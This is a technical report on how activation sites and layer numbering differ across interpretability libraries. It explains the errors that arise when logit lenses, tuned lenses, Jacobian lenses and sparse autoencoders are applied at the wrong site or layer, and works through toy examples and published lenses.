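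In models that use LayerNorm, the second pass also recentres and rescales the learned shift that the first pass added, then adds the shift again.

To avoid the error, a researcher can multiply the last entry by the unembedding alone, or copy the last block's output with a hook and treat it like every other state. According to vLLM's documentation page *Hidden State Extraction*, the output vLLM saves for the last layer has not been through the output norm, so a researcher who skips the norm there, as they would in Transformers, leaves out the gain. With the same gains and a final state of (2.5, 2), the correct scores are in the ratio 2.5 to 2.8 and B leads, but skipping the norm gives scores of 2.5 and 2, which puts A ahead.

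### A drop at the last layer

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* reports a result that looks like double normalisation, although the paper explains it differently. It applies the logit lens to families of prompts such as "Paris is the capital of" and records how often the top token is the right answer at each layer. Accuracy is zero through most of the model and rises sharply in the last quarter, but in some models it then falls sharply at the last layer. On geography prompts in a Qwen model, accuracy at the last layer, layer 27, was 0.002.

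The paper attributes the collapse to a layer-norm mismatch, in which the lens applies the final norm to states the model didn't learn it for. As evidence, it reports training a tuned lens, which applies a separate affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector) to each layer's vector before the norm. With that lens, accuracy at layer 27 rose to 0.576.

A mismatch of this kind can distort readings in the middle of a model, but it is a poor explanation for errors at the last layer, where the lens should reproduce the model's own prediction and so be equally accurate. Gemma-2-2B got 65.7 percent of the arithmetic prompts right, but the lens at its last layer got 57.3 percent. On geography, the model got 60.1 percent and the lens got 28.0 percent. The vector the paper labels as the last layer therefore can't be the unnormalised output of the last block.

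The paper doesn't describe how it extracted its states. If it used `hidden_states` without the embedding, as the probe paper did, the last vector had already been through the final norm. If it kept the embedding as layer 0, its last layer was the input to the last block. Either choice would produce a gap like Gemma's.

Its results for two models that are not transformers are evidence for double normalisation. On three families of prompts, lens accuracy in Mamba-1.4B, which has 48 layers, peaked at layer 46 at 77.0, 55.0 and 51.5 percent. In RWKV-1.6B, which has 24 layers, it peaked at layer 22 at 75.0, 67.0 and 54.5 percent on the same three families. Each peak equalled the model's own accuracy to the last digit given. In both models, lens accuracy dropped at the next layer, which was the last.

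Six exact matches would be expected if the second-to-last vector was the true final state and the last vector was its normalised copy. They would be very unlikely if another layer still had to run after the second-to-last vector. The vectors could end up in these positions if the software's list for these models doesn't start with the embedding, so that removing the first entry shifts everything by one.

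The success of the tuned lens is consistent with this explanation. Its affine map can divide each coordinate of $y$ by its gain, which leaves $x/\rho(x)$, and the norm then gives the correct result. Training would therefore correct a doubly normalised state just as it would correct a genuine mismatch.

Double normalisation explains the results in other models less well. Two families of prompts in Llama-3.1-8B and three in Mistral-7B had their highest lens accuracy at layer 31, apparently the last, where double normalisation should lower it. The effect would be small if the gains in those models' final norms are nearly equal, but the paper doesn't report them. In Gemma, the tuned lens failed to remove the drop, and the paper suggests that the model represents information differently in its final layer. Double normalisation alone doesn't explain that failure either, since the tuned lens's map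 could in principle have undone the gain. Double normalisation most likely caused at least the collapse in Qwen. Applying the lens to a copy of the last block's output, captured with a hook, would settle the question, because the accuracy would have to equal the model's.

### When a block returns a tensor instead of a tuple

Hooks and NNsight avoid the normalised entry because they read the block directly, but they provide whatever the block's code returns. In older versions of Transformers, this was a tuple with the residual stream as element 0, so interpretability code for these models often takes `output[0]`.

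From Transformers 4.54 on, Llama and Qwen blocks return the activation array itself instead of a tuple containing it. Dumas reports that this change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments. Code that takes element 0 of the output still runs, but it now gets the activations for only the first prompt in the batch.

Suppose a researcher runs eight prompts of 20 tokens each through a model whose stream is 4096 coordinates wide. Before the change, `output[0]` was an 8 × 20 × 4096 array. After the change, it is a 20 × 4096 array containing only the first prompt's vectors. These are still stream states from the right block and have the right width, so a lens will run on them. An average over all tokens will also have the right width, but it will leave out seven of the eight prompts.

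Interventions can fail in the same way. Steering adds a chosen direction to the stream to change what a model writes. If the code adds it to `output[0]` in place, it steers all eight prompts under the old version but only one under the new version. The average effect over the batch then shrinks to roughly an eighth, and a researcher could easily conclude that the direction hardly works.

With a single prompt, the values are unchanged but an axis has disappeared, so later steps may run along the wrong one. For example, averaging over axis 1 now averages over the 4096 coordinates instead of the tokens and returns one number per token. The result has the wrong width, which usually causes an error soon afterwards. Selecting the last token with an index for all three axes fails immediately.

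nnterp removes the ambiguity by always returning the array through `layers_output`, whatever the block itself returns, and the checks it runs when loading a model caught the change on the first day. It also hides differences in naming. The list of blocks is `model.transformer.h` in GPT-2 and `model.model.layers` in Llama, but it is `layers` for both in nnterp, and `layers_output[5]` is the output of the sixth block in either model. The wrapper also offers `layers_input`, so `layers_input[20]` and `layers_output[19]` refer to the same vector.

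According to Dumas, TransformerLens gets its uniform names by reimplementing each model, which keeps the names stable when Hugging Face changes its code but can introduce small numerical differences from the original. NNsight runs Hugging Face's own implementation, so its activations match the original model exactly, but any change to that code can affect its users.

### Layer numbers in vLLM

vLLM gained hidden-state extraction in version 0.18.0, mainly to help people train draft models. A draft model is a small model that proposes tokens for a large one to check, which speeds up generation, and several designs take the large model's internal states as input. Schmitt-Ulms, in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, explains that developers could already generate these states with Transformers, but that small mismatches between the two libraries' states were a source of bugs.

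vLLM's layer numbering matches that of `hidden_states`. The Llama code that vLLM published before the extraction feature saves the stream just before running block k (counting from 0) if k is on the user's list, so number 20 is the state after 20 blocks. The loop in that code ends before it can save the state after the last block. The extraction feature does provide that state, under a number equal to the model's total number of layers. Schmitt-Ulms, for example, requests layers 3, 18, 33 and 36 from Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers. If the numbers referred to block outputs counted from 0, the highest would be 35.

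Someone who moves an analysis from Transformers to vLLM can keep the same layer numbers and will get the same kind of vector for each, except the first and last. For the last number, Transformers returns a normalised state and vLLM returns a raw one. In the older vLLM code, a request for number 0 would fail because the program would try to add a residual that doesn't exist yet.

vLLM saves the states in an array whose axes are the tokens, the extracted layers and the coordinates of the stream. The layer axis covers only the layers that the user requested, so its positions are not layer numbers. If the user requests layers 3, 18, 33 and 36, position 3 along that axis holds the state after 36 blocks, and the state after three blocks is at position 0. The older model code also saves states in order of depth, whatever order the user lists them in. Storing only a few layers saves space, since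 four layers of an 8,000-token text already take up 268 megabytes in Schmitt-Ulms's example, but users then need to keep the list of requested layers with the file.

Splitting a model across several devices could also change the numbering. When consecutive blocks sit on different devices, the older code restarts its counter from 0 on each device, and only the last device returns its saved states. For a 32-block model split in half, a request for number 3 would return the state after 19 blocks. Schmitt-Ulms lists two other ways of dividing the work as supported, and neither splits the sequence of blocks across devices.

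### Blocks that return the stream in two parts

Hooking a block in vLLM is riskier than using the extraction feature, because the block's output is not the residual stream. To save time, many inference engines merge the addition of a sublayer's output with the normalisation that follows it. The addition for one block's MLP then happens inside the next block. The Llama block in vLLM's code works like this, with `x` as the working vector and `residual` as the running stream:

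```
x, residual = norm1(x, residual)   # residual is now resid_pre
x = Attn(x)
x, residual = norm2(x, residual)   # residual is now resid_mid
x = MLP(x)
return x, residual                 # mlp_out and resid_mid
```

Each norm adds its two inputs, keeps the sum as the new `residual` and returns a normalised copy of it as `x`. In the first block there is nothing to add yet, so the embedding becomes the residual. When a block ends, the MLP's output has not yet been added to the residual stream, so a hook receives two vectors, neither of which is the state after the block.

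For example, in block 2 of the made-up model from the previous section, the stream is (6, 4) after attention, and the MLP then adds (0, 3).

| What the researcher reads | Site | Vector (A, B) | Leading token |
|---|---|---|---|
| element 0 | mlp_out | (0, 3) | B by 3 |
| element 1 | resid_mid | (6, 4) | A by 2 |
| the sum of both | resid_post | (6, 7) | B by 1 |

Element 0 even has the correct leading token here, but its lead of 3 is only the size of one MLP's push.

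The names make the mistake more likely. In vLLM's code, `hidden_states` is the working vector, which contains the MLP's output at the end of a block, while in Transformers it is the list of stream states. A researcher used to taking `output[0]` will also get an array of plausible vectors from either library. On a Llama model, that array is the stream for all prompts in Transformers before 4.54, the stream for one prompt in later versions, and an MLP output in vLLM.

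The extraction code avoids the problem by adding the two parts and saving the sum. At the end of the model, the final norm does the last addition, and the program keeps only the normalised result. The ordinary output of vLLM's Llama model has therefore been through the final norm, like the last entry in Transformers. The state the extraction code saves for the last layer has not been through that norm.

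Adding both saved elements of a hooked block recovers resid_post, apart from rounding error. Element 1 alone still gives a consistent series of mid-block states, provided it is labeled resid_mid. The stream can't be rebuilt from element 0 alone, because it lacks the attention outputs and the embedding.

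## What goes wrong when a fitted lens is used at the wrong site?

A fitted lens has separate parameters for each layer, estimated from activations or gradients at one site. If it is applied to a vector from another site, the readout is right for neither site, and changing the label doesn't help. A logit-lens readout from the wrong block boundary needs only a new label, because the logit lens applies the same final norm and unembedding to every vector.

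### Fitting a tuned lens

The logit lens ignores whatever the remaining blocks would add to the state. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, point out that the additions may be far from zero on average, in which case the final norm receives an unusual vector. They therefore add a constant vector $b_l$ to stand in for the missing average. They also multiply the state by a matrix $A_l$, because the directions in which states vary most change with depth. This gives

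$$\text{TunedLens}_l(h)=W_U\cdot\text{norm}(A_l h+b_l).$$

Belrose and colleagues call the pair $(A_l, b_l)$ a translator and train one for each layer. They run the model on ordinary text, apply the lens to the state at layer $l$, and compare the resulting probabilities with the ones the model itself produces at the end:

$$\min_{A_l,\,b_l}\ \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{final}}\,\|\,p_{\text{lens}})\big].$$

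The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are equal. Training changes only the translator. Each translator starts as the identity, so an untrained tuned lens is the logit lens. Training lasts 250 steps of $2^{18}$ tokens each, or about 66 million tokens.

The average in this formula covers vectors from one site only. If training leaves $A_l$ at the identity, the constant for a block's input has to supply the average contribution of that block and all later ones, while the constant for its output has to supply only that of the later blocks. Applying the output's translator to the input therefore leaves out that block's average contribution.

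Using a fitted lens at the wrong site usually makes its predictions only slightly worse. Belrose and colleagues tested each translator for Pythia 12B on the other layers and found that predictions got only modestly worse on nearby ones. However, two coordinates with very high variance appear in the stream around layer 4, and translators trained on states with those coordinates do worse on states without them than translators trained without them do on states that have them. A lens trained on block outputs but applied to block inputs has this worse mismatch at the block where the two coordinates appear, because the block's output has them and its input doesn't.

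The paper is unclear about which site a translator's number refers to. Its text describes the hidden state at layer $l$ as the result of all layers up to and including $l$, which would make it the output of block $l$. But its equation for a layer is $h_{l+1}=h_l+F_l(h_l)$, which makes $h_l$ the input of block $l$.

The software follows the equation. *Tuned Lens*, the library documentation from FAR and EleutherAI, describes a lens that replaces the last $m$ of a model's $n$ layers and reads the stream at layer $n-m$. Counting blocks from 0, that is the input of block $n-m$, the first one the lens skips. *Estimating Prediction Confidence with Tuned Lens*, a tutorial for the interpretability library Inseq, pairs translator 0 of the 12-block GPT-2 with the embedding and translator 11 with the input of the last block. The tutorial no longer works with the current tuned-lens library, so it is evidence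 only for the older code.

### Fitting a J-lens

A J-lens isn't trained to match the model's prediction. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, instead measure how a small change to the stream at one layer alters the stream near the end of the model. The Jacobian matrix collects these effects. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the change in coordinate $i$ of the late vector per unit of change in coordinate $j$ of the earlier one. Gurnee and colleagues average this matrix over prompts, over source positions $t$, and over the current and all later target positions $t'$:

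$$J_l=\mathbb{E}_{\text{prompt},\,t,\,t'\ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right],\qquad \text{lens}_l(h)=\text{softmax}\big(W_U\cdot\text{norm}(J_l h)\big).$$

The averaging is meant to separate what a vector generally disposes the model to say from the use one particular prompt makes of it. The standard corpus is 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens. The calculation goes as follows:

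1. Run the model on a prompt and keep the stream at every layer and position.
2. Choose coordinate $i$ of the target state, set its gradient to 1 at every position, and run backpropagation, the procedure that works out derivatives from the end of a network towards its beginning. For each source position, this gives the derivative of coordinate $i$ summed over all target positions. Attention only looks backwards, so targets before the source contribute nothing.
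3. Average over source positions. The result is row $i$ of the prompt's matrix, and one backward pass yields that row for all layers.
4. Repeat for the other coordinates, then average the matrices over prompts.

The formula averages over target positions, while the procedure sums over them. If all sequences are equally long and every pair of positions counts equally, the two results differ only by a constant factor, which the final norm removes. The README of *jacobian-lens*, Anthropic's reference code, also describes a sum over targets followed by an average over sources. With the sum, the matrix from the target state to itself is exactly the identity.

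### A block left out or counted twice

A toy model makes the mismatch exact. Its stream has one coordinate for token A and one for token B, and its last two blocks are linear, so a Jacobian describes them perfectly. Block 2 adds A's coordinate to B's, and block 3 doubles B's coordinate. A stream that enters block 2 as (3, 1) leaves it as (3, 4) and leaves block 3 as (3, 8). With the output of block 3 as the target, the matrices for the two sites are

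$$J_{\text{output of 2}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad J_{\text{input of 2}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\2&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

| Vector | Matrix | Result (A, B) | Leading token |
|---|---|---|---|
| input, (3, 1) | input | (3, 8) | B by 5 |
| output, (3, 4) | output | (3, 8) | B by 5 |
| input, (3, 1) | output | (3, 2) | A by 1 |
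| output, (3, 4) | input | (3, 14) | B by 11 |

Each matrix recovers the true final state when applied to the vector from its own site. Applying the output's matrix to the input vector leaves out block 2, and the wrong token ranks first. Applying the input's matrix to the output vector counts block 2 twice, which more than doubles B's lead. Real blocks aren't linear and real J-lenses are averages, so the error won't be this simple, but it will still come from leaving out a block or counting it twice.

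A lens fitted on block inputs works if its user also reads block inputs. Errors arise when a lens and a vector have the same layer number but come from different sites, which is an easy mistake to make because libraries number layers differently. Anthropic's J-lens code captures block outputs, so matrix 20 belongs with entry 21 of `hidden_states` in Transformers. In the Inseq tutorial, translator 20 of a tuned lens would belong with entry 20. A researcher who feeds entry 20 to both lenses gives the J-lens the wrong vector. If each lens gets its proper vector, the comparison "at layer 20" is between states one block apart.

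Some J-lenses use yet another numbering. *The Jacobian lens*, an interactive tutorial with a lens for the 24-block Qwen3.5-0.8B, numbers its fitted matrices from 1 to 23 by how many blocks have run, and sets matrix 24 to the identity. Its matrix 17 is for the state after 17 blocks, and Anthropic's code would store the matrix for that state under 16.

### Four failed attempts at an Olmo 3 lens

The Hugging Face model card *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* (2026) shows how hard these errors are to notice. It describes lenses computed for 24 checkpoints (saved copies from different stages of training) of Olmo 3 7B, a 32-block model from the Allen Institute for AI, to see how a J-lens changes during training. A full matrix for this model is 4096 by 4096. For most checkpoints, only the products of the transposed layer-20 matrix with 32 random directions were stored, using the same 32 directions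 each time.

The author went through four wrong attempts. Every version returned plausible numbers and a sensible pattern across tokens, and the mistakes came to light only when the author compared the results with a lens someone else had published. The card lists four conventions that the code has to follow:

| Choice | Convention | What the alternative does |
|---|---|---|
| Source site | output of block $l$ | the input gives the neighbouring layer's matrix |
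| Target site | output of block 30, the second-to-last | the output of block 31 adds the effect of one more block |
| Source positions | all but the first four and the last | the last position adds a term close to the identity |
| Averaging | within each prompt, then across prompts | pooling all positions gives long prompts more weight |

No token follows the last position, so its sum over targets has a single term, and most of what reaches the target is the original vector, carried along by the residual stream. In a 128-token prompt this would be one position among 124, so its influence is slight, but it grows in shorter prompts. The order of averaging also matters, but only when prompts differ in length. If one prompt has 100 usable positions and another has 20, pooling all positions gives the first prompt five times the weight of the second, whereas averaging within each prompt first gives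 them equal weight.

The reference was a J-lens for Qwen3.5-4B, evidently the one in *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a collection covering eight models. When the author captured block inputs by mistake, the result still matched the published lens at a cosine of 0.96, and the author thought the discrepancy looked more like noise than a bug. After all the corrections, the cosine was 0.9984 over 12 concept tokens, and the vectors' lengths agreed to within 0.2 percent.

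To find out how much noise to expect, the author fitted the same Olmo checkpoint on two separate samples of 25 prompts. The two lenses agreed at 0.9870. Expressed as angles, that is about 9 degrees of disagreement from sampling, against 16 degrees for the wrong site. So the site error was larger than the noise, but one can only know this after measuring the noise. (The comparison is a little loose, since the 0.96 apparently comes from Qwen and the 0.9870 from Olmo.)

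The lens fitted with the corrected code matched the published lens more closely than two lenses fitted on different samples from one checkpoint match each other, probably because the author copied the recipe stored with the published lens, including 25 documents from the same small dataset. If these were the same documents, both lenses contain the same sampling error, which cancels in the comparison. In that case, the 0.9984 match is good evidence that the code is right, but it doesn't show that 25 prompts are enough for a precise lens.

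The card also reports that late in training, when the model had largely settled, 1,814 further steps lowered the cosine to 0.9735. A site error at one checkpoint but not at the next would lower it to around 0.96, so anyone studying training could mistake the error for a somewhat longer stretch of learning.

In early layers, even a researcher who has measured the sampling noise may miss a site mismatch. *Anthropic's J-lens*, a 2026 LessWrong post, split a corpus in half and fitted a lens for GPT-2 Medium on each half. The sampling error fell with the square root of the number of prompts and was about four times as large at layer 4 as at layer 20, so layer 4 needs about 16 times as many prompts for equal precision. If an early Olmo layer were four times as noisy as the layer that gave the 0.9870, two 25-prompt samples would agree at only about 0.83, and a mismatch that lowered agreement by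 0.04 would be indistinguishable from noise. *olmo-3-7b-jlens*, the card of a separate project on the Instruct versions of the model, warns that shallow layers can remain imprecise even with 1,000 prompts.

The words in the readout wouldn't have settled the matter either. The card *Qwen3-8B Jacobian Lens (jlens)* reports a test prompt about the currency of the country shaped like a boot. Tokens for Italy appear at layers between 18 and 26, and tokens for the euro at layer 27. A concept that persists over so many layers would probably still appear if the lens were off by one layer. A tuned lens's readout can be even less sensitive to a mismatch. Gurnee and colleagues found that in roughly the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came entirely from the constant $b_l$, which is the same whatever vector the researcher supplies.

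### Why the cosine was so high

A cosine of 0.96 sounds like near-perfect agreement, but a J-lens starts with a large overlap with any other J-lens for a model of the same width. The residual stream carries every vector forward unchanged and adds to it, so the Jacobian contains the identity matrix. For a direction $v$,

$$J^\top v = v + (J-I)^\top v .$$

The first term would be there if the blocks had learned nothing. Only the second depends on what they compute. Take two models whose second terms, $a$ and $b$, are at right angles to $v$ and to each other, and let $v$ have length 1. The cosine between the two results is

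$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+\lVert a\rVert^2)(1+\lVert b\rVert^2)}} .$$

If $a$ and $b$ are each as long as $v$, the cosine is 0.5, although the models share nothing except the residual connection. The Olmo card reports a similar cosine, 0.509, between a randomly initialised copy of the model and the fully trained one. Subtracting $v$ from both sides first lowered the score to 0.008. It also made the measure monotone over training, whereas the raw cosine greatly understated how much the lens had changed.

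The same correction would make the site error look worse. If the second terms are as long as $v$ and at right angles to it, a raw cosine of 0.96 means that the cosine between the second terms is only 0.92. If they are half as long, it is 0.80. These figures only illustrate the scale of the effect, because the card reports only the raw cosine for that error.

How much the identity dominates depends on depth. In Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues compared each token's J-lens vector with its logit-lens vector, which is what the J-lens would use if $J_l$ were the identity. The two are almost orthogonal in the first third of the model. Their cosine similarity then rises to about 0.7 over some 20 layers and approaches 1 in the last few. A raw comparison of two lenses is therefore least informative near the output, where even matrices from different sites are nearly the same.

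### The target has a site too

The Jacobian connects two states, and the layer number usually identifies only the earlier one. The later state differs between published lenses. The Olmo card lists it as the output of the second-to-last block, with a warning that the target is not the last layer. The Qwen3-8B card lists block 35, the last of that model's 36 blocks, as the default target.

Anthropic's own documents support both the final and the penultimate layer as the lens's target. Gurnee and colleagues define the lens with the final-layer residual stream in the main text, but they state in the appendix that the default lens for Sonnet 4.5, which they use throughout, targets the penultimate layer. Their pseudocode slightly later describes the target as "by default final". The README of *jacobian-lens* defines the matrix as the derivative of $h_{\text{final}}$ and gives no other default.

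People who reuse the method have split accordingly:

| Lens | Blocks in the model | Target (counting from 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 32 | output of block 30 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, in the eight-model collection | 32 | output of block 30 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | output of block 35 |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | 36 | output of block 35 |
| Inkling | 66 | output of block 65 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, in the interactive tutorial | 24 | output of block 23, before the final norm |

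The fine-tuned Qwen3-4B lens comes from *DAPO Math Jacobian matrices*, whose code follows Anthropic's estimator and again defaults to the last block. The lens for Inkling, a Thinking Machines model, comes from *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)*. The eight-model collection uses Anthropic's official fitting function but sets the target to the penultimate layer, and it describes this as the recipe faithful to the paper. However, *R-lens*, the post that announced the collection, describes a J-lens as starting from the final-layer stream. These inconsistencies most likely arise because the released software defaults to the last block, while the paper's experiments stopped one block earlier.

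Gurnee and colleagues stopped before the last block since including it sometimes made the readouts noisier, perhaps because that block specialises in calibrating the next-token prediction. In their tests, the penultimate target with the usual averaging recovered intermediate concepts slightly better, but results were fairly consistent across all the recipes they tried, so the choice hardly matters for the paper's broad findings.

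The choice of target matters more for individual readouts. In the toy model, a lens whose target is the output of block 3 maps the state (3, 1) at the input of block 2 to (3, 8), so B leads by 5. A lens whose target is the output of block 2 maps the same state to (3, 4), so B leads by only 1. In either lens, the matrix for the target itself is the identity, but in a 36-block model that matrix is number 34 in one lens and 35 in the other. At layer 34, the first lens would therefore give a plain logit-lens readout, while the second would apply a fitted matrix.

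A comparison between the published lenses for Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3-8B would therefore reflect differences in both the models and the lenses' targets. The Qwen3.5-4B lens also uses only 25 prompts and skips the first four positions of each, while the Qwen3-8B lens uses 1,000 prompts from another corpus and skips the first 16.

Tuned lenses have a similar complication. For most models, Belrose and colleagues train the translator so that its output goes straight to the final norm. For GPT-Neo, they keep the last transformer layer, so the translator's output passes through that layer before the norm. Anyone who applies such a translator without the last layer is reading a vector that still needs to pass through it.

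### What "layer 7" means for sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. An encoder computes a strength for each feature, most of them zero, and a decoder adds up the corresponding directions to reconstruct the original vector:

$$f=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,f+b_{\text{dec}} .$$

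Here $\sigma$ sets weak responses to zero. Training makes $\hat{x}$ approximate $x$ with few active features. As with a tuned lens, the training vectors all come from a single site.

Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues such features, has a page for each feature in the "res-jb" set that Joseph Bloom trained on GPT-2 Small. Feature 11,561 of layer 7 responds to proper nouns beginning with J, and its direction raises the scores of continuations such as "igsaw" and "upiter". Its page lists the hook point as `blocks.7.hook_resid_pre`, the input of block 7.

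Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope set for the residual stream uses block outputs, while res-jb uses block inputs. Neuronpedia lists the hook for layer 1 of Gemma-2-2B as `blocks.1.hook_resid_post`, and by the same naming layer 7 is the output of block 7. "Layer 7" therefore means the stream after seven blocks in res-jb and after eight in Gemma Scope. Someone who plots both sets by relative depth and treats the res-jb features from GPT-2 as block outputs will place the layer 7 features at 8/12 of the model's depth (67 percent) instead of 7/12 (58 percent).

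The encoder's threshold can turn a small difference between sites into a missing feature. In the three-block model from earlier in the report, token B's coordinate is 4 at the input of block 2 and 7 at its output. A feature that activates when this coordinate exceeds 5 is inactive at the input and active at the output. A researcher who gave the input vector to an encoder fitted at the output would conclude that the model had not yet represented the feature, and the list of active features would not reveal the error.

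Steering with a feature's direction also requires the right site. If a researcher adds a direction from layer 7 of res-jb to the output of block 7, the addition comes too late to affect block 7. To translate that direction into words with a J-lens fitted on block outputs, the researcher needs the matrix for layer 6, because the output of block 6 is the input of block 7.

Even a single page can be ambiguous about the site. *OLMo-3-7B-Think Sparse Autoencoders* (dams2005) describes autoencoders trained on the residual stream after each layer, but its generic loading example gives `blocks.8.hook_resid_pre` as a typical name. A user who took the site from that example would feed the layer-8 autoencoder the output of block 7 instead of block 8.

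## Does a fixed activation site make readouts from different layers comparable?

Reading every layer at the same site means that the readouts are taken at different depths but are otherwise taken from the same place. The lens can still cause some of the difference between them. Every lens relies on an assumption about how the model stores information at a given depth, and that assumption may hold in one layer and fail in the next. Two readouts can then differ even though the stream contains the same information at both layers.

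Suppose again that the stream has two coordinates, the scores of tokens A and B, and that the last block swaps them. It can do this by ordinary residual addition, for example by receiving (1, 3), adding (2, −2) and passing on (3, 1). The logit lens puts B ahead by 2 at the block's input and A ahead by 2 at its output. But the swap is reversible, so the stream holds the same information before and after it. A J-lens fitted at the block's input includes the swap in its matrix, so it puts A ahead by 2 there, as the logit lens does at the output.

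### Coordinates that change with depth

In *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, John Hewitt of Columbia University disputes a common justification for the logit lens, that the residual stream is linear. A late state is the sum of everything that earlier sublayers added. But if a researcher adds a vector to an early state, the late state doesn't just shift by that vector, because the later sublayers receive different inputs and so compute different outputs. Being a sum is also a weak property, since even a network without residual connections has it, with a weight of 1 on the most recent layer and 0 on all the others.

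Hewitt concludes that the architecture gives no reason in advance to trust the logit lens, and that researchers should judge the method by its results. He allows that residual connections may make it easier for training to find functions in which additive changes carry through. This is close to nostalgebraist's original explanation, which also relied on a tendency of trained models rather than a guarantee. The objection applies less strongly to the J-lens, which measures how a change travels through the remaining blocks instead of assuming that it travels unaltered. It still applies because the J-lens replaces all those blocks with a single average matrix.

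Logit lens results vary a lot between models. In 2023, Belrose and colleagues tried the logit lens on GPT-Neo-2.7B, using part of the abstract of "Attention Is All You Need" as the prompt. The logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21, while the tuned lens did. On BLOOM and OPT-125M, the logit lens's top token in more than half the layers was often the input token. A curve across layers for either model would mostly reflect the input token in some layers and the predicted next token in others.

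They also measured the drift directly by comparing different layers' covariance matrices, which record how much each coordinate varies across tokens and which coordinates vary together. In Pythia 12B, the matrices became less similar the more layers separated them, and the final layer's matrix often differed sharply from those just before it. One layer's translator tended to do worse on another layer when their covariances were less similar, with a rank correlation of −0.78 between similarity and the added loss. This is only indirect evidence about any particular token, because one answer's direction could stay fixed while most others drift.

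*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) gives a different explanation for why logit-lens curves tend to rise so late. In its account, the residual stream reaches token coordinates only in the last few layers because those layers write the prediction into these coordinates, not because earlier content gradually turns towards them. If this is right, a late jump reflects real computation, but it may mark when the model put the answer into output form rather than when it computed the answer.

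### A longer stream

The stream grows longer with depth, and the final norm removes that length before the unembedding. The length still affects how much a new contribution counts. Let $r(h)=w\cdot h/\rho(h)$ be A's lead after RMSNorm, as in the earlier section on mismatches, and let $\hat h$ be the stream's direction, scaled to length 1. The effect of a small addition is given by the gradient

$$\nabla r(h)=\frac{1}{\rho(h)}\Big(w-(w\cdot\hat h)\,\hat h\Big).$$

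The bracketed term is the part of $w$ perpendicular to the stream, because an addition that only stretches the stream doesn't change the readout. Because of the factor in front, the same addition has half the effect on a stream twice as long.

The states (3, 1) and (30, 10) both give A a lead of 0.89. If a sublayer adds one point to B, the lead falls to 0.39 in the first case and to 0.84 in the second. The same update causes a drop about nine times as large in the stream with the smaller norm. A curve can therefore stay nearly flat in late layers even when the sublayer outputs there are as large as those that caused an early jump.

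The stream is short in early blocks, so an update of a given size changes it proportionally more. *READ* (2026) reports how far each block moved the stream in a video model built from selective-scan layers instead of attention. The median was 24 percent of the stream's length, but the first block moved it by 97 percent. Transformers will have different figures, though the size of an update relative to the stream matters in any model with a normalised readout.

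Without the norm, a curve of raw scores can rise just because the stream gets longer. The raw lead is 2 points in (3, 1) but 20 in (30, 10). Raw J-lens scores can also drift for a second reason. Gurnee and colleagues sometimes score a state by its dot product with one token's J-lens vector, and *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports that the derivatives behind those vectors are larger in early layers and shrink towards the output. The lengths of the state and the lens vector therefore both change with depth, so a threshold chosen at one layer will probably be wrong at another. Gurnee and colleagues also use the cosine, which removes both lengths.

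### A few very large coordinates

In many models, a few coordinates have far larger values than the rest, but only at some depths. In Pythia 12B, two such coordinates appear in the stream around layer 4 and dominate its covariance so strongly that Belrose and colleagues saw the smooth drift only after removing them.

One such coordinate is enough to disturb a readout. Suppose a stream has 4096 coordinates, all of size 1, and therefore an RMS of 1. If a block raises one of them to 100, the RMS rises to about 1.86, and the norm then shrinks the other 4095 by 46 percent. Their contribution to every logit falls by the same proportion, even though the block didn't change them. The final norm's gain can suppress the large coordinate, but it can't undo this shrinkage for layers that have the outlier without also affecting layers that don't.

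The large coordinate also inflates cosine similarity. Two such states that share it but are otherwise unrelated have a cosine of about 0.71, so a high cosine between neighbouring layers is poor evidence that they store words in the same directions.

### Bias towards frequent tokens

A lens can also favour certain tokens regardless of the text. Belrose and colleagues measured this bias by averaging each token's lens probability over many texts and comparing the averages with the model's own. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens's averages differed from the model's by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, a model about 75 times larger, differ by only 0.0068 bits. A token's probability can therefore rise from layer to layer just because the lens's bias against it is shrinking.

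Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, got opposite results from two lenses on the same models. With the tuned lens, more than 75 percent of the top tokens at the first layer of Pythia-6.9B were among the ten most frequent tokens, compared with 33 percent of the model's final predictions. With the logit lens, those ten tokens made up a minority of the top tokens in early layers, and most top tokens came from outside the thousand most frequent. The researchers trust the tuned lens and conclude that models begin with statistical guesses, which later layers refine.

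To check that the training loss wasn't responsible, they trained a new lens in which the word "the" counted a thousand times less. "The" was still the top prediction in early layers most of the time, so it's unlikely that the loss gave too much weight to common words. This doesn't show that the guess comes from the stream, however. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, as mentioned in the previous section, the early tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens comes entirely from a constant that is the same for every input. If Pythia's lens works the same way, the "early guess" is mostly an average that training stored in the lens. Feeding the lens states from unrelated texts would help settle this, because a constant would produce the same frequent tokens whatever the text.

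The unembedding matrix makes such biases easy to produce. *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings* (2026) finds that removing certain directions from it changes the logits of frequent tokens much more than those of rare ones. A small drift along one of these directions could raise or lower the logits of many common words together.

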